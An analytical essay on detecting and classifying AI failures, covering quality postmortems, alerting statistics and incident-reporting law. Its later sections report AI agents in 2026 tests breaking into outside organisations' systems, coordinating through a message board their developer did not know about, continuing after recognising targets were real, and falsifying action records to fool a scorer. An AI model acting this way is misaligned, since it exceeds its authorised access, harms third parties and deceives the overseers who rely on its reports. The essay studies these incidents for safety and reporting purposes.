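Staff can already use the first version to count the case, compare it with similar complaints and see which logs to request. The symptom stays the same after the investigation. If a coder renamed it after its cause, as "stale index answer", it would be impossible to measure how well the symptom predicts the cause. The coder should change it only if the observation was wrong, for example if the receipt was for a different lamp.

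The missing alarm is only a "probable" cause because an engineer can rerun the model but can't find out whether the staff would have acted on an alarm in time.

The record also needs a history of its changes:

| Date | Change | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 5 November | Opened with five possible causes | Customer's complaint |
| 6 November | False rule in the weights: possible to probable | A similar case in June has that label |
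| 10 November | Lost message and website cache: possible to ruled out. Stale index: possible to probable | Logs of the model's input and output |
| 12 November | Stale index: probable to certain. False rule in the weights: probable to unlikely. System prompt: possible to unlikely | Replays, including 200 with the original input, of which 194 were wrong |
| 13 November | Stale index traced to file names with spaces. Missing alarm added | The rebuild job's code |
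| 20 November | Harm updated | Refund |

Each entry should also name the person who made the change. The mistaken change on 6 November stays in the history because it shows where the error came from. Whoever corrects it on 12 November should reopen the June case, since its label may have been a guess as well. Dated changes also let the retailer reproduce an old count. A report written on 7 November would have counted this case under the model's weights, and anyone who later finds a different total can see why.

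If the retailer deleted its logs after two weeks, the logs from 14 October would have been gone before the customer complained. The engineer could still find the August page in the index and the bug in the job, so she could grade the stale index as "probable". She would grade the lost message as "unassessable", because no record would show what the model had received.

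## Detecting failures

Nobody at the retailer knew the assistant was quoting an old returns policy until the customer complained, about nine weeks after the rebuild job skipped the new policy.

An automatic alert could have shortened those nine weeks. A cause alert goes off when a known fault occurs, such as the rebuild job skipping a file. It would have warned the retailer before any customer asked about returns, but it would have missed a bad system prompt or false information in the weights. A symptom alert goes off when the assistant behaves wrongly, whatever the cause. For example, a program could ask the assistant every hour how long a customer has to return a lamp bought today, and warn staff if the answer isn't thirty days.

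The hourly question would catch failures from several of the causes discussed, and probably from some that nobody has thought of. But it can detect a failure only after the assistant has started giving wrong answers, and only in the parts of the system it tests. It would miss an old answer in the website's cache unless the program read the website, and a dropped message unless the test conversation had more than one message.

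### Alert on symptoms, debug with causes

Ewaschuk's rule in *My Philosophy on Alerting*, based on seven years of being on call for services at Google, is to alert people on symptoms and use causes for debugging. He argues that users care whether their queries fail and whether their results are fresh, not whether a database server is down or a data update failed. By that reasoning, the retailer should watch for stale answers rather than a failed rebuild job.

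He gives three reasons. A team has to catch the symptom anyway, because it can have causes nobody has listed. If the team also has an alert for the cause, it has to tune both alerts and deal with duplicates. And a cause sometimes doesn't produce its supposedly inevitable result, for example when a server is down because an engineer is replacing it and the others have taken over its work.

He suggests that each symptom alert still include a short list of the cause rules active at that moment. An engineer who learns that 10.7% of requests are failing, and sees "user database down" on the list, knows where to look first. A badly tuned cause rule then adds a line for her to read but doesn't wake her at night.

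Ewaschuk allows some alerts on causes. Some problems have no symptoms until it is too late, such as storage that is about to run out. Others are too small to see among ordinary failures. If 0.01% of a service's requests normally fail and a known event makes another 0.001% fail, an alert on the event will catch what an alert on the failure rate misses. He also accepts that watching from the outermost point can hide important differences. A slow credit card check may be tolerable when slow browsing is not, and a team may have to measure deeper in the system to tell them apart. In its edited version of his advice, Google tells engineers that the only causes to worry about are "very definite, very imminent" ones.

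The rule works best when symptoms are easy to measure, such as slow pages and error messages. A wrong answer from an AI assistant usually arrives promptly with a success code. Google notes that only end-to-end tests can detect a service that returns the wrong content, and nobody can write a test for every question a customer might ask. An AI team therefore has more reason than Ewaschuk did to add alerts for causes, if they are as definite as "this policy file is newer than its copy in the index". That condition will almost certainly lead to wrong answers, and a program can check for it every night.

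### Three bugs at once

"The answers have got worse" is a much harder symptom to watch for. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes three bugs that overlapped in August and September 2025 in the systems that serve its Claude models:

| Bug | Start | Models and extent | What went wrong | Main fix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routing error | 5 August | 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests at first, 16% in the worst hour on 31 August | Short requests went to servers set up for very long inputs, and the answers were worse | Corrected routing from 4 September |
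| Output corruption | 25 August | Opus 4 and 4.1 until 28 August, Sonnet 4 until 2 September | Thai or Chinese characters in English answers, obvious syntax errors in code | Rollback on 2 September |
| Compiler bug | 25 or 26 August (Anthropic gives both dates) | Haiku 3.5, possibly some Sonnet 4 and Opus 3 | The software sometimes discarded the likeliest next token | Rollbacks on 4 and 12 September |

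Users began to complain in early August, but Anthropic couldn't distinguish the complaints from normal variation in feedback. On 29 August a routine change to load balancing sent many more requests to the wrong servers. Complaints jumped that day, but staff didn't immediately connect them to the change.

The reports contradicted each other because users were having different experiences. Routing was "sticky", so a user whose request reached the wrong server was likely to stay there for follow-up messages, while a colleague using the same model noticed nothing. About 30% of the people who used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, during this period had at least one misrouted message. Misrouting also varied by platform, peaking at 0.18% of Sonnet 4 requests on Amazon's service and staying below 0.0004% on Google's.

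Anthropic says its evaluations missed the problem because the tests were noisy and Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. A rough calculation shows how a broad test can miss a fault that affects few requests. Suppose a model normally passes 80% of 1,000 test questions, and a fault halves its chance of passing on the requests it affects. If the fault affects 0.8% of requests, the expected score falls by about 0.3 points, while chance alone moves the score by about 1.3 points from one run to the next. If it affects 16%, the expected score falls by 6.4 points, which is hard to miss. A test run before release or on separate servers wouldn't detect a routing error at all. Anthropic has since said it will run evaluations continuously on the systems that serve customers.

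Privacy rules also slowed the search, because they limited when engineers could read conversations that users hadn't sent in as feedback. I think the privacy is worth the delay, but a company with strict rules depends more on what its users choose to report.

The public notices show how the engineers gradually separated the causes. The first, quoted in Willison's *Claude Opus 4.1 and Opus 4 degraded quality*, attributed 56.5 hours of poor answers from Opus 4.1 to a single software rollout. The dates match those of the output corruption, which apparently continued on Sonnet 4 for another five days. A 9 September notice, quoted in Willison's *Anthropic status* (2025), listed two further issues. Anthropic's *Model output quality* (2025) added Opus 3 to the affected models on 12 September. Closing the incident after finding one cause would have been a mistake, even though that cause was real.

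Specific symptoms helped more than general ones. Thai characters in the middle of an English answer are so rare in normal use that a few examples are enough to start a search, and Anthropic has added a test for them to its release process. The compiler bug was the hardest of the three, because its effects changed with unrelated conditions, including whether debugging tools were switched on. Its history also shows why nobody could have written a cause alert for it:

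1. In December 2024, engineers found that the software sometimes dropped the likeliest token, and they added a workaround.
2. They later traced this to a mismatch in numerical precision between different parts of the calculation.
3. In August 2025 they corrected the mismatch and removed the workaround, which no longer seemed necessary.
4. The workaround had also been hiding a separate bug in a shortcut for finding the likeliest tokens, and that bug now became active.

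Anthropic never reproduced the compiler bug on Sonnet 4, but it rolled back the change there anyway. The record for that model should therefore list the bug only as a possible cause.

### The same pattern at OpenAI, and again in 2026

OpenAI investigated similar complaints about Codex, its programming agent, in October 2025. *Ghosts in the Codex Machine* (Tibo, 2025) reports that neither the team's own use nor its main product metrics showed a problem. The team changed its feedback command so that engineers could trace a complaint to the exact hardware behind it, and was soon sorting more than 100 reports a day. It found several small causes and no single large one. The small causes included slightly worse results on some older hardware and a loss of accuracy in long conversations that the software had summarised several times.

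Some Codex users also saw the agent switch to another language in the middle of an answer. This closely resembles Anthropic's output corruption, but Tibo traces it to a bug in the code that restricts which tokens the model may choose. He estimates that it affected less than 0.25% of sessions. An engineer who had read Anthropic's report and checked the server configuration first would have lost time.

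The investigation may not have found everything. In *Ghost in the Codex Machine*, a developer named Fitch says that a fault shipped on 1 October 2025 and was still there when he reported it in January 2026. By his account, the program fell back to a different way of running with no obvious error message, and users could say only that it felt slow.

In April 2026 Anthropic published a second postmortem with much the same plot. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces a month of complaints to three changes:

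- On 4 March, Claude Code began to use medium instead of high reasoning effort by default. Anthropic reversed this on 7 April, after users objected.
- On 26 March, an update meant to delete a model's old reasoning once, after an hour's idleness, began to delete it on every later turn. The model seemed forgetful and repeated itself until the fix on 10 April.
- On 16 April, a new line in the system prompt told the model to keep its text short. It made the model's code worse, and Anthropic removed it on 20 April.

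The changes affected different users at different times, so together they looked like one broad, inconsistent decline. Internal use and evaluations again failed to reproduce the problem at first, partly because an unrelated change hid the second fault in most sessions. The prompt change had passed several weeks of testing, and a 3% drop appeared only during the investigation, in one of a broader set of evaluations.

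All three changes were in the products built around the model, so tests that called the model directly would have found nothing wrong. The first and third were also deliberate decisions, which a list of technical faults wouldn't have included. The failures therefore don't show that Anthropic had learned nothing in seven months. The second change had a symptom that a program could count, because each deletion forced the system to reprocess text it would otherwise have kept in a cache. Anthropic believes this explains separate complaints that usage limits were running out too fast. A sudden rise in reprocessed text might have been easier to detect than forgetfulness.

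Detection isn't always this slow. According to IsDown's *Degraded outputs quality from Haiku 4.5* (2025), Anthropic fixed another quality fault that November within about 20 hours. Perhaps its monitoring had improved or the fault was easier to see.

### When every request succeeds

Pandey and Singh (2026), in *Failure Atlas*, describe a silent failure that resembles the dropped message in the lamp case. It arose in a gateway, a program that sits between an application and several model suppliers and passes requests along. The gateway kept the conversation histories in a shared store and handled each request in four steps:

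1. Read the conversation history.
2. Add the new message.
3. Send everything to the model and wait for the reply.
4. Write the updated history back.

When two requests overlap, both read the same history and each adds its own message. The slower request then overwrites the faster one's version, so the faster one's message disappears from the conversation. Fragments of other people's conversations also got into the histories because all the requests shared one store. Every request returned HTTP 200, the standard code for success, and response times and error rates stayed normal.

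The gateway preserved nearly all the context it should have when handling five conversations at a time, but only about 28% when handling 100. Pandey and Singh noticed only because they were running a separate test of whether the model stayed consistent over a long conversation.

One paper sorts failures by the layer of the system where they arise and by whether they are "loud" or "silent", and concludes that the most severe ones are silent. The evidence is thin. The catalogue has only five entries, two of them silent, and both authors work for Metriqual, a company in the field. The lost-turn bug occurred in their own test system, with a simulated model supplier, so it shows that the failure can happen but not how often it does. They also considered a separate scale for severity but dropped it because they held that detectability almost entirely determines severity, which comes close to assuming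 their conclusion. Yet one of their loud failures, in which 100 agents kept retrying at the same moment, made a quarter of requests fail permanently.

Engineers report and fix what their monitors detect, so public bug lists probably undercount silent failures.

Whether a failure is silent also depends on what people measure. In the second silent entry, a gateway gave every tool request the same index number, so the client joined the instructions for two tools into one unreadable string. No error appeared until the next turn, when the string failed to parse and the engineers went looking for a network problem. A system that compared the number of messages a customer sent with the number that reached the model would detect the lost turn. This check doesn't require judging the quality of an answer, and it would catch any fault that drops a message, including ones nobody has listed.

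### How often people notice first

The best figures on who detects failures come from Microsoft. Chen, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services*, compared incidents in the company's generative-AI services with incidents in its other cloud services, from June 2020 to February 2024:

| | Generative AI | Other services |
|---|---|---|
| Incidents reported by people | 38.3% | 13.7% |
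| Incidents reported by monitors | 61.7% | 86.3% |
| False alarms among monitors' reports | 11.0% | 3.8% |
| False alarms among people's reports | 6.6% | 4.8% |

The monitors for generative AI left people to find more of the failures and also raised more false alarms. One reason is that nearly half of the AI services were still in development or preview, and many of their monitors were adapted from tools built for other kinds of service. Another is that in 14.5% of the serious incidents, the service ran without error but returned a bad answer or filtered content wrongly. Users often found these failures first.

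Failures reported by monitors are easier to send to the right team than those reported by people, because a monitor's report usually names the failing service. Chen and colleagues found that 14.3% of the AI incidents reported by people had to move to another team, compared with about 9% of those reported by monitors. Engineers also resolved the incidents reported by monitors faster.

These figures come from one company and end in early 2024. They also cover only incidents that people or monitors detected, so the share of all failures that monitors catch must be lower than 61.7%, by an unknown amount.

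### Why most alerts can be false

A false alarm rate of 11% is tolerable, though Ewaschuk thinks even 10% deserves a closer look. Ewaschuk calls an alert "broken" if it is right less than half the time. Alerts on individual AI answers can have much higher false alarm rates, even when they are based on a sensible symptom.

Suppose the retailer's assistant gives 100,000 answers a day, and a fault affects 0.8% of them, as Anthropic's routing error did at first. The retailer treats it as a warning sign when a customer asks the same question again. Say customers do this after 30% of the affected answers and 5% of the others:

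| | Answers | Customer asks again |
|---|---|---|
| Affected by the fault | 800 | 240 |
| Not affected | 99,200 | 4,960 |
| Total | 100,000 | 5,200 |

Of the 5,200 alerts, 4,960 are false, or 95%. The symptom is six times as common after affected answers, but there are 124 times as many unaffected ones. In general, if p is the share of answers with the fault, s the share of those that show the symptom, and f the share of the other answers that show it too, then

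P(fault | alert) = p × s / (p × s + (1 − p) × f)

In this case, the alert is right about 4.6% of the time. If the fault spreads to 16% of answers, the same alert is right 53% of the time, without any improvement to the alert itself. This may be part of why Anthropic found the early complaints so hard to interpret.

One remedy is to monitor a rarer symptom. Suppose foreign characters appear in 10% of affected answers and 0.01% of the others. The retailer would get 80 true alerts and about 10 false ones, so 89% of alerts would be correct, but it would miss 720 of the 800 affected answers. Monitoring this symptom would therefore work well for learning that a fault exists but poorly for finding every customer who received a wrong answer.

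Another remedy is to have a separate program review the 5,200 alerts. If it confirms 80% of the true alerts and wrongly confirms 5% of the false ones, 192 true and 248 false alerts remain, so 44% of those are true. This works only if the two checks make different mistakes. A reviewing model that relies on the same stale index would approve the wrong answers.

The retailer could also count repeated questions each day instead of judging single answers. About 5,000 customers would ask again on a day without the fault, and about 5,200 on a day with it. An increase of 200 should stand out from chance variation, which is about 70, but sales, holidays and new products might move the total by several hundred. Sorting the answers by server makes the fault much easier to detect. If all 800 affected answers came from one small group of servers, that group would have 240 repeated questions instead of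 the expected 40. OpenAI's decision to link complaints to hardware makes this kind of comparison possible.

### What public health learned from counting symptoms

Health departments have long tracked symptom totals. In syndromic surveillance, they count things like emergency visits for fever or diarrhoea, sales of cold medicine and school absences, before anyone has a diagnosis. The method spread in the United States after the anthrax attacks of 2001, because officials feared another attack and laboratory results can take days.

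Monitoring symptoms can detect problems that nobody was looking for. After the power cut of August 2003, New York City's health monitoring system showed a rise in diarrhoea across the city, although no one had set up an alert for power cuts. Investigators interviewed patients and linked the illness to meat and seafood, which had probably spoiled in warm refrigerators.

False alarms have been a constant problem. Many of New York's early signals coincided with seasonal influenza and stomach viruses, and when officials followed up local clusters, they rarely found an outbreak. Some false alarms happen by chance. A department that tracks four syndromes at 50 hospitals has 200 daily counts, and if each exceeds its threshold by chance once in 100 days, the staff will get two false alarms a day on average. An AI company that sorts complaints by model, platform and group of servers has the same problem.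 Splitting the data helps it find hidden faults but also produces more false alarms.

Publicity also distorts complaint counts. Google Flu Trends estimated influenza from people's web searches, and in early 2013 its figure was about twice the official share of doctor visits for flu-like illness. Heavy news coverage had probably led healthy people to search. Complaints about an AI model can rise in the same way after a popular post claims that it has got worse, so a team should check whether the new complaints describe specific problems or just repeat the post.

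Public health officials often wait to see whether a signal lasts into the next day or appears in a second source, such as pharmacy sales, before they send anyone to investigate. An AI team can likewise wait to see whether complaints continue or a scheduled test question shows the same problem. Waiting does little harm when a fault makes some answers worse for a month. It doesn't work for a failure like the Cursor agent's deletion of a database in nine seconds, where an alert is useful only if it goes off before the command runs.

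## Reporting and counting failures

The shortest reporting deadline in the EU's AI Act is two days, so waiting a day to see whether a signal lasts, though often sensible, uses up half of it. With deadlines this short, a company often has to report a failure before anyone has found the cause. The retailer's engineer needed a week to establish that a stale index had produced the lamp answer, even though she had full logs and could rerun the model.

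### What a company can know in fifteen days

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing on hacking exercises escaped their isolated test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI linked its agents to the break-in on 20 July. OpenAI (2026) published a first account the next day and updated it a week later. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI researchers described in early August how the agents had communicated. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) later gave a fuller explanation.

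| Date | Days since 20 July | What OpenAI made public |
|---|---|---|
| 21 July | 1 | Several of its models, tested with reduced safeguards, had broken into Hugging Face to get test solutions |
| 28 July | 8 | The models had also used four accounts on four other services |
| 5 August | 16 | The agents had helped each other through a message board that the company didn't know about |
| 26 August | 37 | Four patterns of misbehaviour had contributed, and staff had seen early signs in late May |

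A fifteen-day deadline would have expired on 4 August, the day before OpenAI's researchers described the message board.

The early reports of what happened held up well, but the early explanation of why is now disputed. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that the agents seemed mainly to want to learn how the automated scorer worked. Most of them already had the answers but wrongly believed the scorer would also check how they had obtained them. OpenAI's August account still lists looking up solutions as a primary driver. So even after five weeks, two groups with access to the agents' transcripts emphasised different motives.

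A first report can reasonably cover what the system did, which version did it, whose systems or health it affected, when it began, when someone noticed, what has stopped it, and which logs the company has kept. Suspected causes can go in a separate field, labelled by certainty. The European Commission does something similar. Sidhu and colleagues report that it first asks only what went wrong and what the likely cause is, and leaves the definitive root cause for the final report. The OECD and Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) instead want detailed causal categories from the start. Those categories make reports easier to compare, but reporters who must choose one on the second day will often be guessing.

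Sidhu and colleagues point out that the Commission doesn't define an incident's "end date", which could mean the date someone fixed the system or the date the harm stopped.

Deciding when the deadline starts is a bigger problem. In late May, one OpenAI team saw an agent using a message board and also saw forbidden internet access. In early July, heavy agent activity brought down an internal service, but the leaders who handled the outage didn't know about the message board. A deadline that runs from the first time anyone in the company sees the symptom would have started in May. Waiting until the company understands what the symptom means would have moved the start to July, and that rule gives more time to companies that investigate slowly.

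### Harm, symptom and cause in the rules

Most reporting rules are based on the harm a failure causes. Article 73 of the AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems, such as those used in hiring or policing, to report an "incident or malfunctioning" that directly or indirectly leads to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of obligations that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. The deadline also depends on the type of harm. Providers have two days to report disrupted infrastructure, ten to report a death and fifteen to report most other cases.

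Article 73 also requires providers to judge cause. A provider must report an incident as soon as it has established a causal link between its system and the incident, or "the reasonable likelihood of such a link". But the final deadline runs from when the provider becomes aware of the incident, so the provider can't wait indefinitely for proof.

This link is only between the AI system and the harm. Suppose a system misreads a scan and a patient dies after the wrong treatment. The provider may see within days that the misreading probably contributed to the death. It doesn't have to know whether poor training data or a change to the scanner caused the misreading. Article 73 allows an incomplete first report, and it requires the provider to inform the authorities before altering the system in ways that could affect a later search for causes.

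The European Commission's *AI Act* (2025), a notice that accompanied draft guidance on Article 73, said the article would apply from August 2026. The Digital Omnibus, an amending law, then postponed the rules for high-risk systems until 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for those built into other products. It appeared in the EU's Official Journal on 24 July 2026 and took effect three days later, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026). The law firm Pinsent Masons listed incident reporting among the delayed duties when it described the provisional deal. However, Article 73 is in a different chapter from most of those duties, so providers should check the amended text before relying on the later dates.

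The law firm A&O Shearman notes that the draft guidance doesn't cover the largest general-purpose models. Article 55 instead requires their developers to report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office "without undue delay". The EU's voluntary code of practice for these models gives developers five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach. According to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, the Commission has said that filing a report is not an admission of wrongdoing.

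California's SB 53 covers developers of the most advanced models and defines four kinds of "critical safety incident". Developers have 15 days from discovery to report one, or 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The table sorts the elements of each rule, including the OECD's definition of an AI incident.

| Rule | Harm required | Symptom named | Causal judgement required |
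|---|---|---|---|
| EU, Article 73 | Death, or serious harm of a listed kind | Only "incident or malfunctioning" | The system led to the harm, directly or indirectly |
| SB 53: model weights | Death or injury | Someone accesses, changes or copies the weights without permission | This resulted in the death or injury |
| SB 53: catastrophic harm | Harm from a "catastrophic risk" | None | The harm came from a risk that the law defines as catastrophic |
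| SB 53: loss of control | Death or injury | The developer loses control of the model | The loss of control caused the death or injury |
| SB 53: deceptive techniques | None | The model subverts its developer's controls or monitoring | The model used deception, in a way that shows materially higher catastrophic risk |
| OECD definition | Any of several listed harms | "Event, circumstance or series of events" | The development, use or malfunction of an AI system led to the harm |

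The deception clause is the only one that applies before anyone has suffered harm, and it requires the most judgement about what a model was doing. According to the California State Assembly's committee analysis of the bill, the clause exempts evaluations designed to elicit deception.

The clause is hard to apply to cases such as OpenAI's agents. METR found that agents had researched ways to falsify the records of their actions, and that about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated contained small successful falsifications. An engineer can confirm these falsifications by comparing a transcript with what the computer ran. But the agents falsified the records to fool an automated scorer, and lawyers could disagree about whether a scorer is part of the developer's "controls or monitoring". They could also disagree about whether the exception applies, since the test was designed to elicit hacking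 but not falsified records.

Lawmakers could have written a criterion based only on symptoms, such as "the record of the model's actions differs from what the model did". That would be easier to check, but developers would also have to report ordinary logging bugs. Requiring a judgement about deception excludes those bugs, but it lets developers make that judgement themselves.

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, adopts California's definition in place of an earlier version's threshold of at least 100 people killed or seriously injured, or a billion dollars in damage. An event should therefore count in both states or in neither. But New York gives developers 72 hours to report, so its initial reports will probably contain fewer established causes than California's, even for the same events.

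The OECD's common reporting framework, published in 2025, is voluntary. Its 29 criteria cover causes in more detail than the laws do. Reporters state whether the AI system was a direct cause or a contributing factor. They can also choose more specific categories, such as overreliance, intentional misuse and human error, and describe failures in the data, the model or the wider system. Distinguishing direct causes from contributing factors is useful, but reporters must first decide how far back to trace the failure. A company that stops at the model's action will call the model the direct cause, but it may call the model a contributing factor if it traces the action back to an open network connection.

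### Aviation's occurrence categories

Aviation authorities have long had a way to code an event before they know why it happened. The Commercial Aviation Safety Team (CAST), a US-based partnership of government and industry, and the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a UN agency, maintain a shared list of occurrence categories. A "runway excursion" means that an aircraft veered off or overran the runway. "Controlled flight into terrain" means that it hit, or nearly hit, the ground, water or an obstacle with no sign that the crew had lost control.

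An official can code a runway excursion on the day it happens, when a wet surface, faulty brakes and a late touchdown are all still possible causes. If an engine fails and the crew then loses control, the event goes in both categories, so nobody has to choose between them. The list of categories has one code for events with too little information to classify and another for events that fit no other category. Investigators record the factors behind an accident separately and have longer to do it. Under ICAO's rules, they send a preliminary report within 30 days and aim to finish the final one within a year.

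The list does contain some causes, including icing, bird strikes and fuel problems. Investigators can often establish these early, and pilots and airports can act on them directly. An AI scheme could make similar exceptions for causes that are easy to confirm, such as a supplier's outage, as long as coders can also record what users experienced.

For agents like OpenAI's, an occurrence category might be "an AI agent gained access to an outside organisation's system without permission". A coder would need the transcript or network logs and the limits of the agent's authority, but wouldn't need to know the agent's goal.

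### Several taxonomies, one definition

The main public repositories classify incidents by harm, cause, or both. CSET separates tangible harm, which requires observable injury, loss or damage, from intangible harm. It also distinguishes harm that has occurred from harm that may occur, then sorts harms into categories such as physical health, financial loss and human rights.

In July 2026 the AI Incident Database showed these counts for the 988 incidents labelled with MIT's causal categories:

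| Field | Most common value | Second value | Other |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entity | AI system, 699 | Human, 281 | 8 |
| Intent | Unintentional, 560 | Intentional, 416 | 12 |
| Timing | After deployment, 958 | Before deployment, 22 | 8 |

MIT defines the entity as whichever one is *presented* as the main cause, so the 699 cases (71%) are those in which someone described the AI system as the main cause, whether or not investigators found it at fault. If one company blames a badly set-up test and another blames its model, a coder could put "human" in one record and "AI" in the other, even if the two models had done the same thing.

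The intent field is also hard to fill in when the system is an agent. It records whether the outcome was expected in pursuit of a goal, but an agent may deliberately break into a system when its developer did not want it to, so the coder has to decide whose goal counts.

Sidhu and colleagues argue that several taxonomies can coexist, but that conflicting definitions must eventually be reconciled. CSET's categories describe what harm occurred and MIT's causal fields describe how it came about, so one record can contain both. A definition determines whether a company must report an event at all, so a company operating under two definitions may have to report the same event in one place but not in another.

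This is mostly right, but the line is less sharp than it looks. Article 73 sets the deadline by category of harm, so two authorities that classified the same harm differently would impose different duties. Conflicting definitions also cause fewer problems in a database than in law. If each record includes whether anyone died, what was damaged and whether the event was a near miss, a researcher can count the same records under the EU's definition and then under California's, but she can't recover events that a narrow definition kept out of the database.

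Reports can disagree about an event even when they use the same definition. The OECD's incident monitor, which publishes AI-generated summaries of news stories, has two entries from 6 August 2026 that apparently describe the same break-in by a Meta model during testing. OECD's *Meta AI Model Exploits Security Flaw and Invades External Systems During Testing* (2026) reports disruption and harm to property, and attributes the break-in to a misconfiguration by Meta's testing partner. OECD's *Meta AI Model Causes Security Breach During Testing* (2026) reports no damage and describes the model itself as misconfigured. Both entries are labelled "AI Incident", so anyone who counts the labels will probably count this event twice.

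### One symptom, several stated causes

OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta disclosed in the summer of 2026 that AI agents had broken into outside organisations' systems during testing. Classifying by symptom puts these cases in one group, although their stated causes differ.

After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs and found six in which a model had done this. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), the six runs involved three models and three organisations. The instructions told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but they had access because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, a company that runs security tests for AI developers. Anthropic concluded that the incidents were "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure", where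 "harness" means the software and set-up around a model.

In a statement quoted in The Star's *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026), Meta also named Irregular, its partner, and attributed the model's internet access to a misconfiguration by that company. Anthropic, by contrast, describes a misunderstanding on both sides.

OpenAI placed much more of the blame on its models. It described agents that cheated for a higher score, kept working on seemingly impossible tasks, communicated without permission and adopted goals from one another. It also blamed missing safeguards and a slow response to early warnings.

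Good evidence supports part of this explanation. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had solved before the incident. Those 198 made up 22% of all tasks but 93% of the tasks discussed on the message board during the incident. OpenAI also tested the same kind of model with the instructions and software it uses for ChatGPT, and reported that the tendency to compromise infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold. These safeguards were missing during the incident, so their absence was probably a joint cause.

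A closer look at the symptoms cuts across the companies' explanations. Getting into an outside system is one symptom, and continuing after signs that it is real is another. Anthropic's three models differed on the second:

- Opus 4.7 recognised in all four of its runs that the target was real and never stopped for that reason.
- Mythos 5 considered the possibility, then convinced itself that it was still in a simulation.
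- An unreleased research model concluded that its target was real and stopped without being told to.

The misconfiguration explains how all three reached the internet, but it can't explain why one of them, Opus 4.7, continued after recognising that its target was real. Similarly, some OpenAI agents wrote that attacking Hugging Face was probably outside their task and then joined in. Others saw the same messages and refused.

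These comparisons rely on the models' written reasoning, which isn't a dependable record of why they acted. Anthropic also cautions that its cases weren't a controlled comparison. But the two symptoms need different fixes. Checking the network before each test guards against accidental access, but it doesn't correct a model that continues when it should stop. Such a model could cause the same trouble in a job where it needs the internet.

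### Who assigns the cause

Each company wrote the first public explanation of its own case and had an interest in what it said. A developer that sells a model would generally prefer to blame a faulty test than a faulty model, because it can correct the test without casting doubt on the product. Blaming a partner shifts some of the responsibility. OpenAI's explanation seems to go more against its own interests, although describing its models as dangerously capable also draws attention to their abilities.

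Anthropic's verdict may be correct even though the company has an interest in it. Its report included facts that weaken the verdict, such as Opus 4.7's failure to stop, and criticised how far Mythos 5 had gone. Anthropic also promised to approach the fixes as if it alone were responsible. Readers therefore have enough information to dispute the label "misconfiguration", which they would not have if Anthropic had published only the label.

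Politicians also have an interest in how failures are classified. In a letter to Meta, the Office of Senator Blunt Rochester (2026) called misconfigurations with testing partners "unacceptable when the stakes are this high" and argued for federal testing standards and disclosure duties. The office did not dispute that a misconfiguration occurred, but treated it as a symptom of weak testing practices across the industry, a cause that Congress could act on.

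Outside investigators help, but they depend on the company for access. METR took no payment from OpenAI, though it accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth about $400,000. Its three investigators spent six days on site and had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents they describe as often unreliable. OpenAI could remove non-public information from the report. METR stood by its conclusions but acknowledged that its wish not to discourage other companies from inviting investigators had affected some judgement calls during drafting and redaction.

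The agreed scope limited which causes METR could find, because it covered what the agents did and wrote during the attack but not the earlier incidents in training. OpenAI attributes the cheating largely to that training, where it says rewards reinforced similar behaviour. METR's report is therefore better evidence about what the agents were trying to do than about how they came to behave that way.

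According to The Decoder, METR has since described what a full investigation of causes would need. Investigators would have to run the models themselves, read complete transcripts, interview staff and search the training data. Ideally, they would also retrain models with parts of that data removed.

Aviation handles this conflict of interest by having a public body, in the United States the National Transportation Safety Board, determine the probable cause of an accident. The airline and the manufacturer supply facts and expertise, but they don't write the conclusion. Under ICAO's rules, the purpose of an investigation is to prevent accidents, not to assign blame, which gives people less reason to hide what they know.

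No comparable body investigates AI incidents, so databases can record a company's explanation without an independent check. OECD's *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026) gives "misconfigured test environments" as the cause without mentioning that this was Anthropic's own finding. It also lists the AI system's task as detecting events or anomalies, although the models were carrying out attacks. Databases should record who assigned each cause, and later counts should separate companies' explanations from those of independent investigators.

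### How many incidents?

The answer for these three companies depends on the grouping. The table uses their disclosures up to the end of August 2026.

| What is counted | OpenAI | Anthropic | Meta | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developers with at least one case | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Organisations whose systems a model broke into | 1 | 3 | 1 | 5 |
| The same, plus other services where a model used someone's account | 5 | 3 | 1 | 9 |
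| Agent runs that took part | About 700 | 6 | At least 1 | At least 700 or so |
| Main stated causes of access | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 or 3 |
| Critical safety incidents under SB 53 | 0 or 1 | Probably 0 | Probably 0 | 0 or 1 |

The number of causes is uncertain because the companies haven't said whether Anthropic's and Meta's models got out through the same error at Irregular. Nobody has reported a death or injury, so the SB 53 row depends mainly on whether falsified transcripts count as deceiving the developer.

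Even affected organisations can be hard to count. In one of Anthropic's incidents, malicious software that the model had published ran on 15 real systems. Anthropic counts one affected organisation, a security company whose infrastructure the model then entered. Someone who counted every organisation that ran the software could get a much higher number.

The number of runs helps an engineer estimate how often a model behaves this way, the number of organisations helps a regulator decide whom to notify, and someone choosing what to fix needs the number of causes. These counts are not interchangeable in a chart of "AI incidents" over time, which could show one event or several hundred for July 2026, depending on which one it uses.

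Public totals often leave out the details needed to convert one total into another. From 2027, California's Office of Emergency Services will publish anonymised, aggregated information about the reports it receives, according to the law firm McGuireWoods (2025). Anonymity may encourage people to report candidly, but outsiders won't be able to regroup the cases unless the office publishes separate counts of events, organisations and causes.

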